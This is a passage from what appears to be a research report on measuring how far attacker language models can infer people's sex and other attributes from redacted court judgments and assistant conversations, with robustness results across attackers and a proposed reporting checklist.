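A court judgment usually mentions several people. For the first person named in each judgment, the attacker's AUC for sex was 0.98, meaning that the attacker almost always gave a man a higher probability of being male than it gave a woman. For everyone else, the AUC was 0.32, worse than random guessing, which would score 0.5.

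The attacker seems to have answered about the first-named person no matter whom the question was about. When the researchers scored its answers about the other people against the first-named person's sex, the AUC was 0.99. The AUC for everyone combined was 0.53, which on its own would suggest that the judgments contain almost no information about anyone's sex.

Vague questions may have contributed. In 73 of 244 cases, the description also fitted someone else in the judgment, and in 40 of those the description was "the applicant". Excluding these 73 cases raised SACC's measured reduction in leakage from 23.9 to 28.0 points and did not change the direction of any comparison.

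### What should carry over to conversations

All of these texts are edited documents rather than conversations with an assistant. The attackers were also small or old models. The 25% figure depends on how similar the eight versions were, so it isn't an estimate of how often a verdict about assistants would change.

The effect of answer order should carry over, because it appeared even without a text. The effect of averaging over attributes should too, because it is arithmetic. Abstentions will matter when the attacker abstains more often on one set of conversations than on the other. In the memory experiment by Kaneko and colleagues, the abstention rates with and without memory differed by only 2 points, and excluding abstentions instead of counting them as wrong changed the excess by at most about a point.

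Mistaking one person for another is probably rarer in chats, where most messages are about the user, but it can still happen when a user asks about a parent's illness or a partner's job. If the profiles include relatives, as Kaneko and colleagues' did, the evaluator can check whether the attacker's wrong answers match a relative's values. The problem with Adaptive's paraphrases shouldn't arise, since the question can always refer to "the user".

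The choice of attacker will matter for conversations too, but a verdict can survive a change of attacker and several other changes. These are the excess leakage figures for memory in two of Kaneko and colleagues' assistants:

| Version of the experiment | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 6 points | 5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as attacker | 8 points | 7 points |
| Kimi K3 as attacker | 9 points | 7 points |
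| Mistral Small 4 playing the users | 11 points | 8 points |
| Mistral users, memory stored as separate facts | 10 points | 10 points |
| Mistral users, only the five most relevant summaries retrieved | 6 points | 3 points |

Every difference is positive and has statistical support, so the direction of the effect is well established for these two assistants with simulated users. The size of the effect is not well established, because the differences range from 3 to 11 points.

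### What a report should state

Duong and colleagues end with a reporting list for edited documents. Adapted to conversations and extended with the failures above, it would ask for:

- The number of users, whether the same users talked to both assistants, and an interval from resampling users. The same 9 points had an interval of 2.5 to 15.5 with pairing and −0.6 to 18.6 without it.
- The number of attributes tested, and which one the evaluator named in advance. A p-value of 0.011 is convincing for one planned attribute but not for the best of 24.
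- The smallest difference the sample could detect, wherever the report says there was no difference. The 144 court judgments could have hidden differences of 4 to 9 points.
- Every attacker used, with its version and reasoning setting, including any that reversed the result. Llama reversed the verdict on blacking out and rewriting.
- The attacker's accuracy on both sets of conversations and the prior, as well as the excess. An excess of 5 points can mean that a strong attacker exposes nearly everyone in both sets.
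- The result for each attribute. Two programs leaked less than SACC on average but more on sex alone.
- The abstention rate in each set and how the score treats abstentions. This choice moved SACC's benefit from 9.5 points to 25.0.
- The wording of the question, the order of the answers and the person it concerns. Pooled results of 0.53 hid an AUC of 0.98 for some people and 0.32 for others.
- How many users the attacker became wrongly confident about. In the swap test, the text that misled the attacker most often ranked as the most private.
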